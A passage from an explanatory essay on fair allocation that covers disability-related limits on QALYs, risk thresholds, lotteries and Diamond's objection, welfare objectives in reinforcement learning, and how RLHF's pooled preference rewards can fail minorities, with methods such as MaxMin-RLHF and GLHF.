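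American law restricts this use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up a research institute to compare treatments, and the U.S. Code (2020) forbids the institute from using cost per QALY as a cost-effectiveness threshold. In a letter to Congress, the National Council on Disability (2021) quotes another provision, which covers Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. It bars officials from using the institute's research in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life "as of lower value" than extending someone else's.

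A federal regulation extends the restriction to organisations that receive money from the US health department. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits them from denying someone a service, or an equal opportunity to get it, by using a tool that places a lower value on extra years of life because of a disability. The rule implements Section 504, a law against disability discrimination.

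That rule survived a lawsuit that seventeen states filed in 2024 to overturn the whole set of regulations containing it. Most of the states later dropped out. In August 2026, Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS asked the court in their *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) to strike down only the provisions about serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions, and the judge agreed on 23 September. DREDF, a disability rights organisation, reports that the other parts of the 2024 regulations remain in force, although the court left the states free to bring their remaining claims again.

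The rule forbids one basis for decisions but leaves the summed objective in place. In a comment on the draft rule, Families USA (2024), a health advocacy group, noted that it prohibited only methods that discount life extension for disabled people. The group asked the health department to confirm that organisations could use the "equal value of life years gained", which counts each additional year the same for everyone. Under that measure, both patients in the example would score 10.

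A planner using that measure would still add up benefits and pass over people who would gain fewer years. The measure also leaves out useful information about the quality of the added years. If two drugs each gave the same patient ten more years, one in severe pain and the other in comfort, those years would count equally. In a 2022 brief, the National Council on Disability described this measure and five other approaches, some of which modify the QALY and some of which avoid it.

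### Absolute bans when everything is risky

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolute bans do not work under uncertainty. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot the skier. Suppose shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill them but absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent, and you cannot be sure which is true.

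A ban on any action that might kill an innocent person would forbid almost everything. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a car allowed no risk of collision would never move. An infinite penalty for killing someone would not help, because even a one-in-a-million chance of incurring it makes the expected penalty infinite, and if every path carries some chance, all paths are rated equally bad.

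The obvious reply is to forbid an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. The Ethics Commission similarly accepted unavoidable risks if automated driving is safer on balance than human driving. It also held that a manufacturer who has done everything reasonable to make a car safe should not be liable for a death the car causes, although the death remains a wrong.

Jackson and Smith replied that thresholds produce contradictions when risks add up. Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance of innocence is below 10%. Two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

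1 − 0.92² = 0.154

or about 15%, so you may not shoot both.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered in 2008 that a constraint protects individuals, so one should compare each person's risk with the threshold separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of dying while innocent, and neither can complain about the other's risk. This fits the idea behind side constraints, since adding the two risks would treat the skiers as parts of a total.

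It doesn't help when many small risks fall on the same person. If 1,000 cars a year pass a pedestrian, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting them, the pedestrian's chance of being hit that year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095

or nearly 10%. Every car could stay within a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Geisslinger and colleagues use a formula of this kind to combine a car's own risks from several possible collisions, but their planner does not add up what a pedestrian faces from other cars. For a single path, it also counts only the highest risk at any one moment, so a long exposure can score the same as a short one.

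A regulator could give each person an annual risk limit and make cars track what remains of it. That would require following people from street to street, and the Ethics Commission called central control of traffic ethically questionable if it could not rule out total surveillance. It would be simpler to divide the annual limit among the cars. To keep the pedestrian's annual risk at 1 in 10,000, each of the 1,000 cars would have to keep its share below about 1 in 10 million. People who walk beside busier roads would still exceed the annual limit, and a threshold strict enough to protect them might stop traffic.

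Someone also has to choose the risk threshold. If it rises when more people stand to benefit, the rule is no longer a ban, because it trades risk against benefits. If it stays fixed, a tiny increase in risk can rule out an action that would save thousands of lives, which is the same difficulty Knight raised about floors.

The problem is less serious for bans on basing decisions on certain traits, such as age, than for bans on causing harm. An engineer can't guarantee that a self-driving car will never kill anyone, but can make sure that its software has no input for age. Another input, such as walking speed, might still reveal a person's age.

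## Fair chances and fair results

Suppose a regulator held every pedestrian's risk of being hit by a self-driving car at 1 in 10,000 a year. In a city of a million pedestrians, cars would still hit about 100 people a year, even though everyone faced the same risk. A designer who wants to protect individuals has to decide whether to protect their prospects beforehand (ex ante) or their actual outcomes (ex post).

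### Diamond's objection

Ann and Bob are equally ill, and a hospital has one dose of a drug that would help either of them equally. It can give the dose to Ann or toss a coin. If the dose is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the total is 1 either way, so a planner who maximises the sum has no reason to toss. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

Diamond objected to Harsanyi's premise that overall goodness follows expected utility theory. If it doesn't matter which of the two gets the dose, the toss leads to an equally good result either way, so it seems no better than choosing Ann. Mongin and Pivato point out that this reasoning relies on only a small part of the theory, roughly the principle that two options are equally good if they turn out equally well in every case. Diamond's view therefore requires rejecting a principle of a kind that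 decision theorists find compelling.

Harsanyi gave two replies in 1975. The first was that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that this assumes what Harsanyi needed to prove, because Diamond's example tests what those standards are. Harsanyi's second reply was that Ann and Bob have already been through a "great lottery of life", in which either could have turned out to be the person the hospital picks, so another toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues countered in 2010 that a planner may treat a lottery over who people are differently from a lottery over what they get. The second reply also excuses too much, because a hospital that always favoured Ann's family could say that Bob might have been born into it.

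The philosopher John Broome explained in 1990 why a lottery can be fair. On his account, some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning duties owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a dose that can't usefully be split, giving each an equal chance of receiving it is the nearest substitute for satisfying their claims equally. Throwing the dose away would also treat the claims equally, but Broome weighs fairness against the good the dose would do.

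Broome also found a way to accept Diamond's judgement and keep Harsanyi's premise. If the hospital simply picks Ann, it treats Bob unfairly, and Broome counts that unfairness as a harm to Bob and so as part of the result. If the harm counts as 0.1, picking Ann is worth 0.9 and tossing the coin is worth 1, so the sum favours the toss. But anyone could defend any preference by describing results more finely, so Broome treats two results as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

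A preference for the coin can also seem inconsistent once the coin has landed. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one present and two children, and would rather draw lots than choose. If her daughter wins, the mother can hand over the present or draw again. Since she preferred a draw to giving her daughter the present, it seems she should draw again, and then again after that. The economist Peter Hammond used the requirement that choices be consistent over time to defend judging by results.

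Machina thinks the mother is rational because she can tell her son that he has had his chance. Her answer depends on remembering the draw. A planner who looks only at the current situation sees no difference between a daughter who won the present in the draw and one whom the mother simply chose to give it to.

### Three ways to allocate a dose

Nash welfare, which multiplies people's returns, makes the disagreement precise. The hospital can multiply Ann's and Bob's expected returns, or it can multiply the returns they get in each outcome and then average the products. The table also includes an option in which the hospital trades its dose for a shipment of two doses that has a 50% chance of spoiling on the way.

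| Option | Returns if heads (Ann, Bob) | Returns if tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected total | Nash welfare of expected returns | Expected Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the dose | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| Both get a dose or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | ¼ | ½ |

With the toss, Ann and Bob each have an expected return of ½, so the product of their expected returns is ¼. But however the coin lands, one of them gets 0, so the product of their actual returns is always 0, and by that measure the toss is no better than picking Ann.

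The shipment gives Ann and Bob the same prospects as the toss, so a planner who looks only at prospects is indifferent between the two, while one who looks at results prefers the shipment because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. A planner who looks only at the sum is indifferent among all three options. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that does not need the axioms of expected utility, but the resulting ranking still gives no weight to equality of prospects or equality of results.

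Making results fairer can mean rejecting a plan that everyone prefers. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a coin decides which of two people does better. Under one plan the winner gets 81 units of well-being and the loser 9, and under another the winner gets 64 and the loser 25. Each person expects 45 units from the first plan and 44.5 from the second, so both would choose the first. But a planner who favours equality by adding the square roots of their results scores the first plan at 9 + 3 = 12 and the second at 8 + 5 = 13. The planner therefore picks the second, which violates Harsanyi's other main premise, the ex ante Pareto principle.

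Protecting people's prospects can widen the gap between their results. Suppose one plan gives Ann 3 units and Bob 1 for certain, and another tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets nothing. The toss equalises their prospects at 2 units each, but the loser ends up with less than Bob would have had under the first plan. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, who devised this example, think policymakers should look at results. They note that doing so typically directs more money to dangers such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people severely.

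Some economists combine the two standards. Averaging the last two columns of the table gives 0 for picking Ann, ⅛ for the toss and ⅜ for the shipment. These scores are consistent with Diamond's judgement and also favour people sharing the same fate. Marc Fleurbaey objects that such averages can have the faults of both standards, since they may rank an option above one that gives everyone better prospects, or above one that turns out better in every case.

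The disagreement matters less when the choice repeats. If the hospital tosses a coin for one dose a week for n weeks, then, without discounting,

Nash welfare of expected returns = n²/4

expected Nash welfare = n(n − 1)/4

For one week these are ¼ and 0, as in the table. For 52 weeks they are 676 and 663, which are close because luck mostly evens out. If the hospital tossed the coin once and gave the winner every dose for a year, they would be 676 and 0. A clinic that holds a new draw every week can therefore come close to satisfying both standards, but a transplant service cannot, because most patients need only one liver.

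### Two objectives for a learning system

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning. If W is the welfare function, a designer can maximise either of these:

W(E[G₁], …, E[G_N])

E[W(G₁, …, G_N)]

The welfare of expected returns protects people's prospects, while expected welfare protects their results. The two are equal when welfare is the sum of people's returns. For Nash welfare in its usual form, and for most other functions that favour equality, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns.

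Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs and evens out only on average. In an example much like theirs, one policy tosses a coin to give one of two users a return of 1 and the other nothing, while a second policy gives each user 0.49 for certain. If welfare is the product of the two users' returns, the coin toss scores higher when welfare is calculated from expected returns (0.25 against 0.2401), but lower when it is calculated for each run and then averaged (0 against 0.2401).

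A designer who protects results must also specify the welfare function more exactly. Fan and colleagues use the square root of the product for two users, which ranks expected returns in the same order as the product does. When the system instead averages welfare over the possible results, the two functions can rank options differently. Suppose the alternative to the shipment is a treatment that gives Ann and Bob 0.6 each for certain. The shipment scores higher on the product, by 0.5 to 0.36, but the certain treatment scores higher on the square root, by 0.6 to 0.5. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk the group should bear together, as well as how much to favour whoever is worse off.

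In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) maximise the welfare of expected returns, where the beneficiaries may be racial, gender or religious groups. The choice of objective may matter less for a large group, because good and bad luck among its members partly cancel out. However, the group's average doesn't show how any one member fares.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected welfare, as Fan and colleagues do, cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear, and that designers must instead maximise the welfare of expected returns. This argument is weak because nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ but gives no reason to prefer prospects to results. The paper's own method also maximises the objective that the paper rejects. At each step, it rewards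 the system for the increase in the welfare of the returns collected so far. These increases add up to the welfare of the final returns, so by maximising their expected total, the system maximises expected welfare. The method's success in balancing the two species is therefore not evidence for protecting prospects instead of results.

### When a policy has to randomise

Cousins and colleagues use a simple problem to show how a concern for prospects changes the best policy. At each step the system gives a reward of 1 to one of two people, and welfare is the smaller of their expected returns. Among policies that ignore the past, the best one gives each person an equal chance of the reward at every step. With an ordinary reward function, by contrast, there is always a best policy that uses no randomness.

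Policy iteration, a standard method of finding good policies, fails on this problem. It starts with some policy, calculates its future returns, and then looks for the best action now, given those returns. Suppose the current policy always favours Ann and γ is 0.9. Ann's rewards from next week onwards are worth 9 today, and Bob's are worth nothing. The best action now is to help Bob, which makes the returns 9 and 1, so the method switches to a policy that always helps Bob. In the next round it switches back to Ann, and it never settles on a policy.

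Taking turns does not help if it means running each person's favourite policy for a while. Cousins and colleagues add a third action that gives both people ⅔. The fairest policy always takes this action, but neither person would choose it for themselves, since each could get 1 from another action. A system that explored by following each person's favourite policy in turn would probably learn too little about the third action to adopt it.

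Randomising also makes a policy harder to inspect. If the hospital gives Ann the dose, it may have tossed a fair coin or it may favour Ann, and that one decision doesn't show which. An inspector needs to know the probabilities or see a long run of decisions.

A planner who judges by results never needs to choose at random, because the expected welfare of a random choice is an average of the welfare each option would bring, and an average cannot exceed its highest value. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) prove this in *When to Ask a Question* for a model of a chatbot that has to guess what a user has left unsaid. They judge the chatbot by users' actual outcomes, so it can always give the same response to the same information and do no worse than if it chose at random.

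### Starting points and memory

Under the welfare of expected returns, the right probabilities can depend on where the system started. Suppose Ann gets the first week's dose whatever the planner does, and from the second week on the planner chooses. If γ is 0.9 and x is Ann's chance of a dose in each later week, their expected returns are equal when

1 + 9x = 9(1 − x)

so x is about 0.44, and Bob's chance is about 0.56. If Bob had received the first dose, the figures would be the other way round. From the second week on, the two cases look exactly alike, yet they call for different policies.

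Cousins and colleagues note that the best policy can ignore everything between the start and the present, but must keep to the plan made at the start. A planner who replans every week forgets Ann's first dose and goes back to equal chances, so Bob never catches up, while one who never replans keeps favouring Bob long after that dose has stopped mattering. This is close to the mother's difficulty after the draw, and Cousins and colleagues do not resolve it. They design a learning method that, after a limited number of exploratory actions, can produce a nearly optimal policy from any situation. They leave the people running the system to decide how often to replan.

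Protecting results requires more memory than protecting prospects. In an example from Fan and colleagues, adapted here to ten users, one user chosen at random receives a reward of 1. The system then reaches a situation that looks the same whoever that user was, and must choose nine of the ten to receive 1 each. If it remembers who received the first reward, it leaves that user out and all ten finish with 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right user only one time in ten. Otherwise someone finishes with 0, so expected Nash welfare is 0.1 instead of 1. A planner concerned only with prospects could leave out a user at random, since each user's expected total would still be 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

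Fan and colleagues built a learning method around such a memory. For each action, it stores a list of predicted future returns, one for each user. It adds these to what each user has received so far and takes the action whose totals give the highest welfare. On a simulated taxi serving several routes, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights they could find, under which the taxi kept to the shortest routes. Memory also made the taxi more efficient, because it could serve one route several times before moving to the next. Without memory, it could be fair only by driving one long loop through all the routes. Fan and colleagues prove that the method's predictions converge, but not that they lead to the best policy.

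### Can a single reward express these aims?

An ordinary reward depends only on the present situation and action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that maximising the expected sum of such rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes, an idea now called the reward hypothesis. Later work has shown which aims it leaves out, including fair division.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, a system faces two situations with the same two actions in each, and must take each action in exactly one of them. One can read this as giving away a dose on Monday and another on Tuesday so that Ann and Bob get one each. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for giving Monday's dose to Ann or Bob, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards for Tuesday's, after any discounting.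 Both fair plans would have to score higher than both unfair ones. But

(a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂) = (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

The two fair plans on the left have the same combined score as the two unfair plans on the right, so the fair plans cannot both score higher than each unfair plan.

A designer who is content with one of the fair plans avoids this problem. A reward of 1 for helping Ann on Monday and Bob on Tuesday is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every policy that involves no chance and depends only on the present situation is optimal under some reward. The problem arises when the reward has to treat several policies as equally acceptable or rank all of them. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments,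 and under nearly all the conditions they tested, some sets had no suitable reward.

Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several people's expected returns. They care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove that a single reward can do this only if the rule ranks policies in the same order as some weighted sum of those returns. They liken this result to Harsanyi's theorem, but their proof needs to consider only the gambles that policies can produce, whereas Harsanyi considered every possible gamble.

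Maximin therefore fails unless the same person is worst off under every policy. In the clinic that person is D, whose chance of taking the medicine never exceeds 0.20, while nobody else's falls below 0.40. A reward that counted only D's medicine would rank the clinic's policies exactly as maximin does, but not if D improved enough to overtake A. A floor also fails unless every policy meets it, no policy can exceed it, or it ranks policies in the same order as the total. This is why the shadow prices in the clinic could not replace the floor that produced them.

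Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what a goal must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold. They assume that a goal ranks possible histories and gambles over histories. If the ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility, some reward can express it, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need one more axiom, which states that when the same event comes before two histories, the difference in value between them may shrink by a factor that depends only on that event.

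Concern for fair results violates this last axiom. If neither Ann nor Bob has had a dose, giving the next one to either is equally good. If Ann has already had one, Bob should get the next. The difference in value between the two choices has gone from zero to a positive number, but multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

Adding each person's running total to the situation solves this problem. The reward at each step can then be the rise in welfare since the last step, as in the inference-time method. If welfare is the smaller of the two returns, giving Ann the first dose earns a reward of 0, because Bob still has 0. Giving Bob the second dose raises the smaller return from 0 to 1 and earns a reward of 1. The rewards add up to 1, the welfare of the final result, and ordinary learning methods apply again.

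Keeping these totals can take a lot of computation. If a clinic makes one visit a week for a year, it can divide the 52 visits among four patients in 26,235 ways, and among twenty patients in more than 80 quadrillion. A neural network can take the totals as inputs without listing every combination, but it has to generalise to combinations that were not in its training data.

Running totals do not help a designer who wants to protect people's prospects. However much history a reward takes into account, the expected reward of a coin toss is the average of the rewards for its two results. If giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, the toss cannot score higher than either. Diamond's preference for the toss violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and adding history to the reward does not change that.

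Floors on chances violate the same axiom, independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. To apply it to the clinic, suppose there is one visit to give and D must have at least a 25% chance of it. Splitting the visit evenly between B and D is then better than always visiting B, which violates the floor. Now suppose that half the time the visit goes to D regardless, and the chosen plan applies only in the other half. D's chance becomes 75% under the even split and 50% under "always visit B". Both plans now meet the floor, so "always visit B" is better because it gives the larger total. Under the independence axiom, mixing the same thing into both plans should not have changed which one is better.

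Broome's approach suggests a different way to enlarge the situation. A designer could make tossing a coin a separate action and add a bonus for its fairness. The size of the bonus would determine whose claims are close enough for a toss. Suppose the clinic has one visit and the bonus is 0.10. A toss between A and B is worth the average of 0.40 and 0.30 plus the bonus, or 0.45, which is better than the 0.40 from visiting A. A toss between A and D is worth only 0.35, so A gets the visit. The system would also need to record that it had already tossed, or it could keep tossing to collect the bonus and never make the visit.

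## Language models trained on many people's preferences

In the clinic, the reward is easy to record because a patient either takes the medicine that week or doesn't. Chatbot designers have no such record of how much an answer helps someone, so they infer a reward from the choices people make when asked to compare answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

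1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number, so that the numbers predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers get higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

For step 2, engineers usually assume that

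chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and an answer whose reward is 1 higher should win about 73% of the time. Each answer has the same reward whoever is choosing, and engineers generally pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how this could harm a minority. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

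Suppose there are 100 students, and that answer B explains the grant while answer A leaves it out. The values are invented:

| Students | Value of A to each | Value of B to each |
|---|---|---|
| 70 better-off students | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 30 poorer students | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total for all 100 | 45 | 62 |

If every student picks the answer that is worth more to them, A wins 70% of the comparisons. The fitted reward for A is then higher than the reward for B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so training pushes the chatbot towards A, although B has the larger total value to the students.

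Now suppose the 30 poorer students prefer B only slightly, valuing it at 0.6 and A at 0.5. The totals become 57 for A and 53 for B, so A is better by that measure. The comparisons are still 70 to 30, so the reward model is the same. Pooled comparisons therefore don't amount to a sum of utilities, because they record which answer each person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no method can always rank answers by their average utility.

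### The hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options. Equivalently, each person gives an answer a score equal to the share of answers they like less, and the rule averages those scores. A person's top answer therefore gets the same score from them whether it is slightly better for them than the rest or changes their life.

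With only two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, it can go against the majority, as in this invented example:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | A | B | C |
| 40 people | B | C | A |

Answer A beats answers B and C 60% of the time each. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though most people prefer A to B. A would have come first if C had not been included in the comparisons, so the outcome depends partly on which other answers are compared.

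The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 people pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Pooling does no harm if people's disagreement has the same spread for every answer and follows a fairly ordinary pattern, because the pooled reward then ranks answers by their average utility. The grant example doesn't meet these conditions because the poorer students care far more about that one piece of information than anyone cares about the alternative.

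### How far from the best total

People sometimes pick the answer they like less, especially when they barely prefer the other, so these mistakes reveal something about how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately. A parameter β sets how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them, and everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

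In the student example with β at 5, each better-off student picks A 62% of the time, while each poorer student picks B 98% of the time. B then wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, and the chatbot learns the answer with the larger total utility. With β at 20, the better-off students pick A 88% of the time, and A wins 62% of the comparisons. More reliable choices make the pooled result worse here because the majority's weak preference then counts almost as much per student as the minority's strong one.

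Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility possible with full knowledge of people's utilities to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes one comparison. Suppose one person gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while twenty people get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. A's total utility is 1, and every other answer's is 0.2. With β at 10, the one person almost always picks A, and each of the twenty picks it 47.5% of the time. A therefore wins 1 + 20 × 0.475 = 10.5 of 21 comparisons, or half. Every other answer also wins half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. If there are many answers, any method will probably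 choose one with a fifth of A's total.

The table gives the limits that follow from the formulas of Gölz and colleagues, for a language model that is free to move as far as it likes from its original behaviour:

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound on distortion under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the figures in the middle column. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of the comparisons, and it doesn't fit a reward for each answer.

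RLHF does much worse when there is a limit on how far training may move the language model from its original behaviour. In an example based on the researchers' proof, with β at 10, nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. One person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. C appears in almost all of the comparisons, but the model hardly ever wrote answers like C before training, and the limit prevents it from starting, so it must choose between A and B. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats it slightly more often (about 2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2 for A) because of the few people who value B. B therefore gets the higher reward, and users get about a five-hundredth of the value they would have had from A. Pooling here puts a tiny group ahead of almost everyone else, so its errors don't always favour the majority. Nash learning has the same guarantee with or without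 the limit.

These are worst cases in populations the researchers constructed, so they don't show how much value actual chatbots lose. The problem may also affect how models are ranked. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same formula to visitors' pooled votes, so its top model isn't necessarily the most useful one on average.

In principle, if each person made many comparisons and engineers recorded who made which, they could estimate how strong each person's preferences are from how consistently that person chose. But even perfect information would only recover the average utility, which is the ordinary summed objective and does not by itself protect minorities.

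### Raising the lowest group's reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward with one for each group of people. Group membership doesn't have to be known in advance, because the program alternates between estimating people's groups from their choices and refitting each group's reward. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest group's reward, which is maximin applied to groups.

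They first prove that a single pooled reward must fail some groups. The gap between what a group gets from the pooled model and what it would get from a model trained for it alone is at least a constant multiplied by

ε × (1 − η)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the population. For two equally distinctive groups with shares of 30% and 70%, this minimum gap is more than twice as large for the smaller one.

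Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews, using the small language model GPT-2. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't mind how long they were, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't mind whether they were positive. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The pooled reward therefore failed the minority, even though a short positive review would have satisfied both groups. The researchers also tested their method on a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and report that it outperformed existing approaches.

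When wishes conflict, maximin needs information that comparisons don't contain. Suppose the program has correctly separated the 70 better-off students from the 30 poorer ones and has learned the values in the table. If the chatbot always gives answer B, the better-off students get 0.5 each, less than the poorer students get. Maximin raises that minimum by making the chatbot give A about 44% of the time, so that both groups average 0.54. This is worse for the poorer students than the plain sum, which would give them B every time.

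The result also depends on where each group's scale starts. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 0.5 to both values for the better-off students would leave every comparison unchanged. But the poorer students would then always be the worse-off group, and the chatbot would always give B. Subtracting 0.5 instead would make it always give A. Engineers could fix the starting points by measuring each group's improvement over the original language model, but a group that the original model served badly would then get no more priority than one it served well.

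*MPO* (2025) presents a method for combining models trained on different preferences. It notes that the maximin objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights. In the example, these weights are 8/9 for the better-off students and 1/9 for the poorer ones. Both answers then score 0.54, a tie like the one that fixed weights produced in the clinic. The paper also notes that both maximin and weighted sums have practical limitations.

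### Groups named in advance

Ramesh and colleagues introduced group-robust preference optimisation in 2024. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes this line of work as minimising the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, so a low loss does not guarantee that the group gets good answers.

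A method that minimizes only the largest group loss can focus on the wrong group. If the members of one group split evenly on every pair of answers, the usual loss for that group can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Another group might agree on everything, so its loss could fall almost to zero. Reducing the second group's loss below 0.69 wouldn't lower the largest loss, so the method doesn't reward it, although that is the group it could help.

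Brodkey and colleagues use the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. If the chatbot knew which students were poor, it could give them B and everyone else A. The total would be 69, higher than if every student got the same answer, and nobody would have to give anything up.

People belong to several groups at once, and many combinations would have too little data to train on separately, a difficulty that also arises with floors for groups. The researchers' method, GLHF, keeps a preferred mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes for all the user's groups, shows the user one pair of answers, and updates the mixes based on which answer the user chooses.

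With enough users, GLHF gives every group at once the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole. With β at 5, for example, the best fixed mix of answers for a group would give it at most 2.53 times as much utility as GLHF does. The factor approaches 1 if almost all the group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but small groups require much more. GLHF needs about 100 times as many users to be as accurate for a group that makes up 1% of them as for a group that includes everyone.

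The main experiment used people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison from each respondent for training, then used held-back ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under GLHF, meaning the best single mix would have given that group 28% more satisfaction than Nash learning did, but only 8% more than GLHF did. GLHF also did better in an exploratory study with six answers to one question, but a language model generated those ratings. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot could write, and a bad choice of coffee does little harm.

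The guarantee covers a group's average, so it does not protect a minority inside the group. The method also does not help when the same decision applies to everyone.

### Whose preferences to protect

All these methods depend on how people are grouped. A program that infers groups from comparisons will find whatever divides people's choices most clearly. That may be a preference for short answers, as in the film reviews, so students who need information about grants might be split among groups that don't share the need. If designers name the groups, they have to know beforehand which ones matter. GLHF also requires each user's group memberships in training and in use, so a poor student may have to reveal their income to benefit.

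Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that works without dividing people into groups. It estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range is wide where people disagree. A cautious designer can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, which works somewhat like maximin.

They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. One version of their model did so for 32.1% when they used its average scores, but for 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of each answer's range of scores. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions stayed at 66.2%. The hidden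 disagreement came from two sets of instructions to raters, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would treat a minority of users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues think it might be dangerous for a model to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Suppose 2% of users want a chatbot to tell them that vaccines are poison. They value that answer at 1 and an accurate one at 0, while everyone else values the false answer at 0.5 and the accurate one at 0.9. Maximin would have the chatbot give the accurate answer only about 36% of the time. Personalising the answers would be no better, since the 2% would get the false one every time.

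A designer cannot use comparisons or utilities to distinguish these users from the students who need to know about grants, because both groups strongly prefer something that most people don't. One alternative is to rule out false or harmful answers with a hard constraint and use the groups' preferences to choose among the rest.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can also write reward functions for other systems, including ones that decide who gets help. ARMMAN, the Indian nonprofit that calls mothers about their health, often needs to change its priorities when it moves into a new region or learns which mothers are at risk. Engineers would normally have to redesign the reward function by hand each time.

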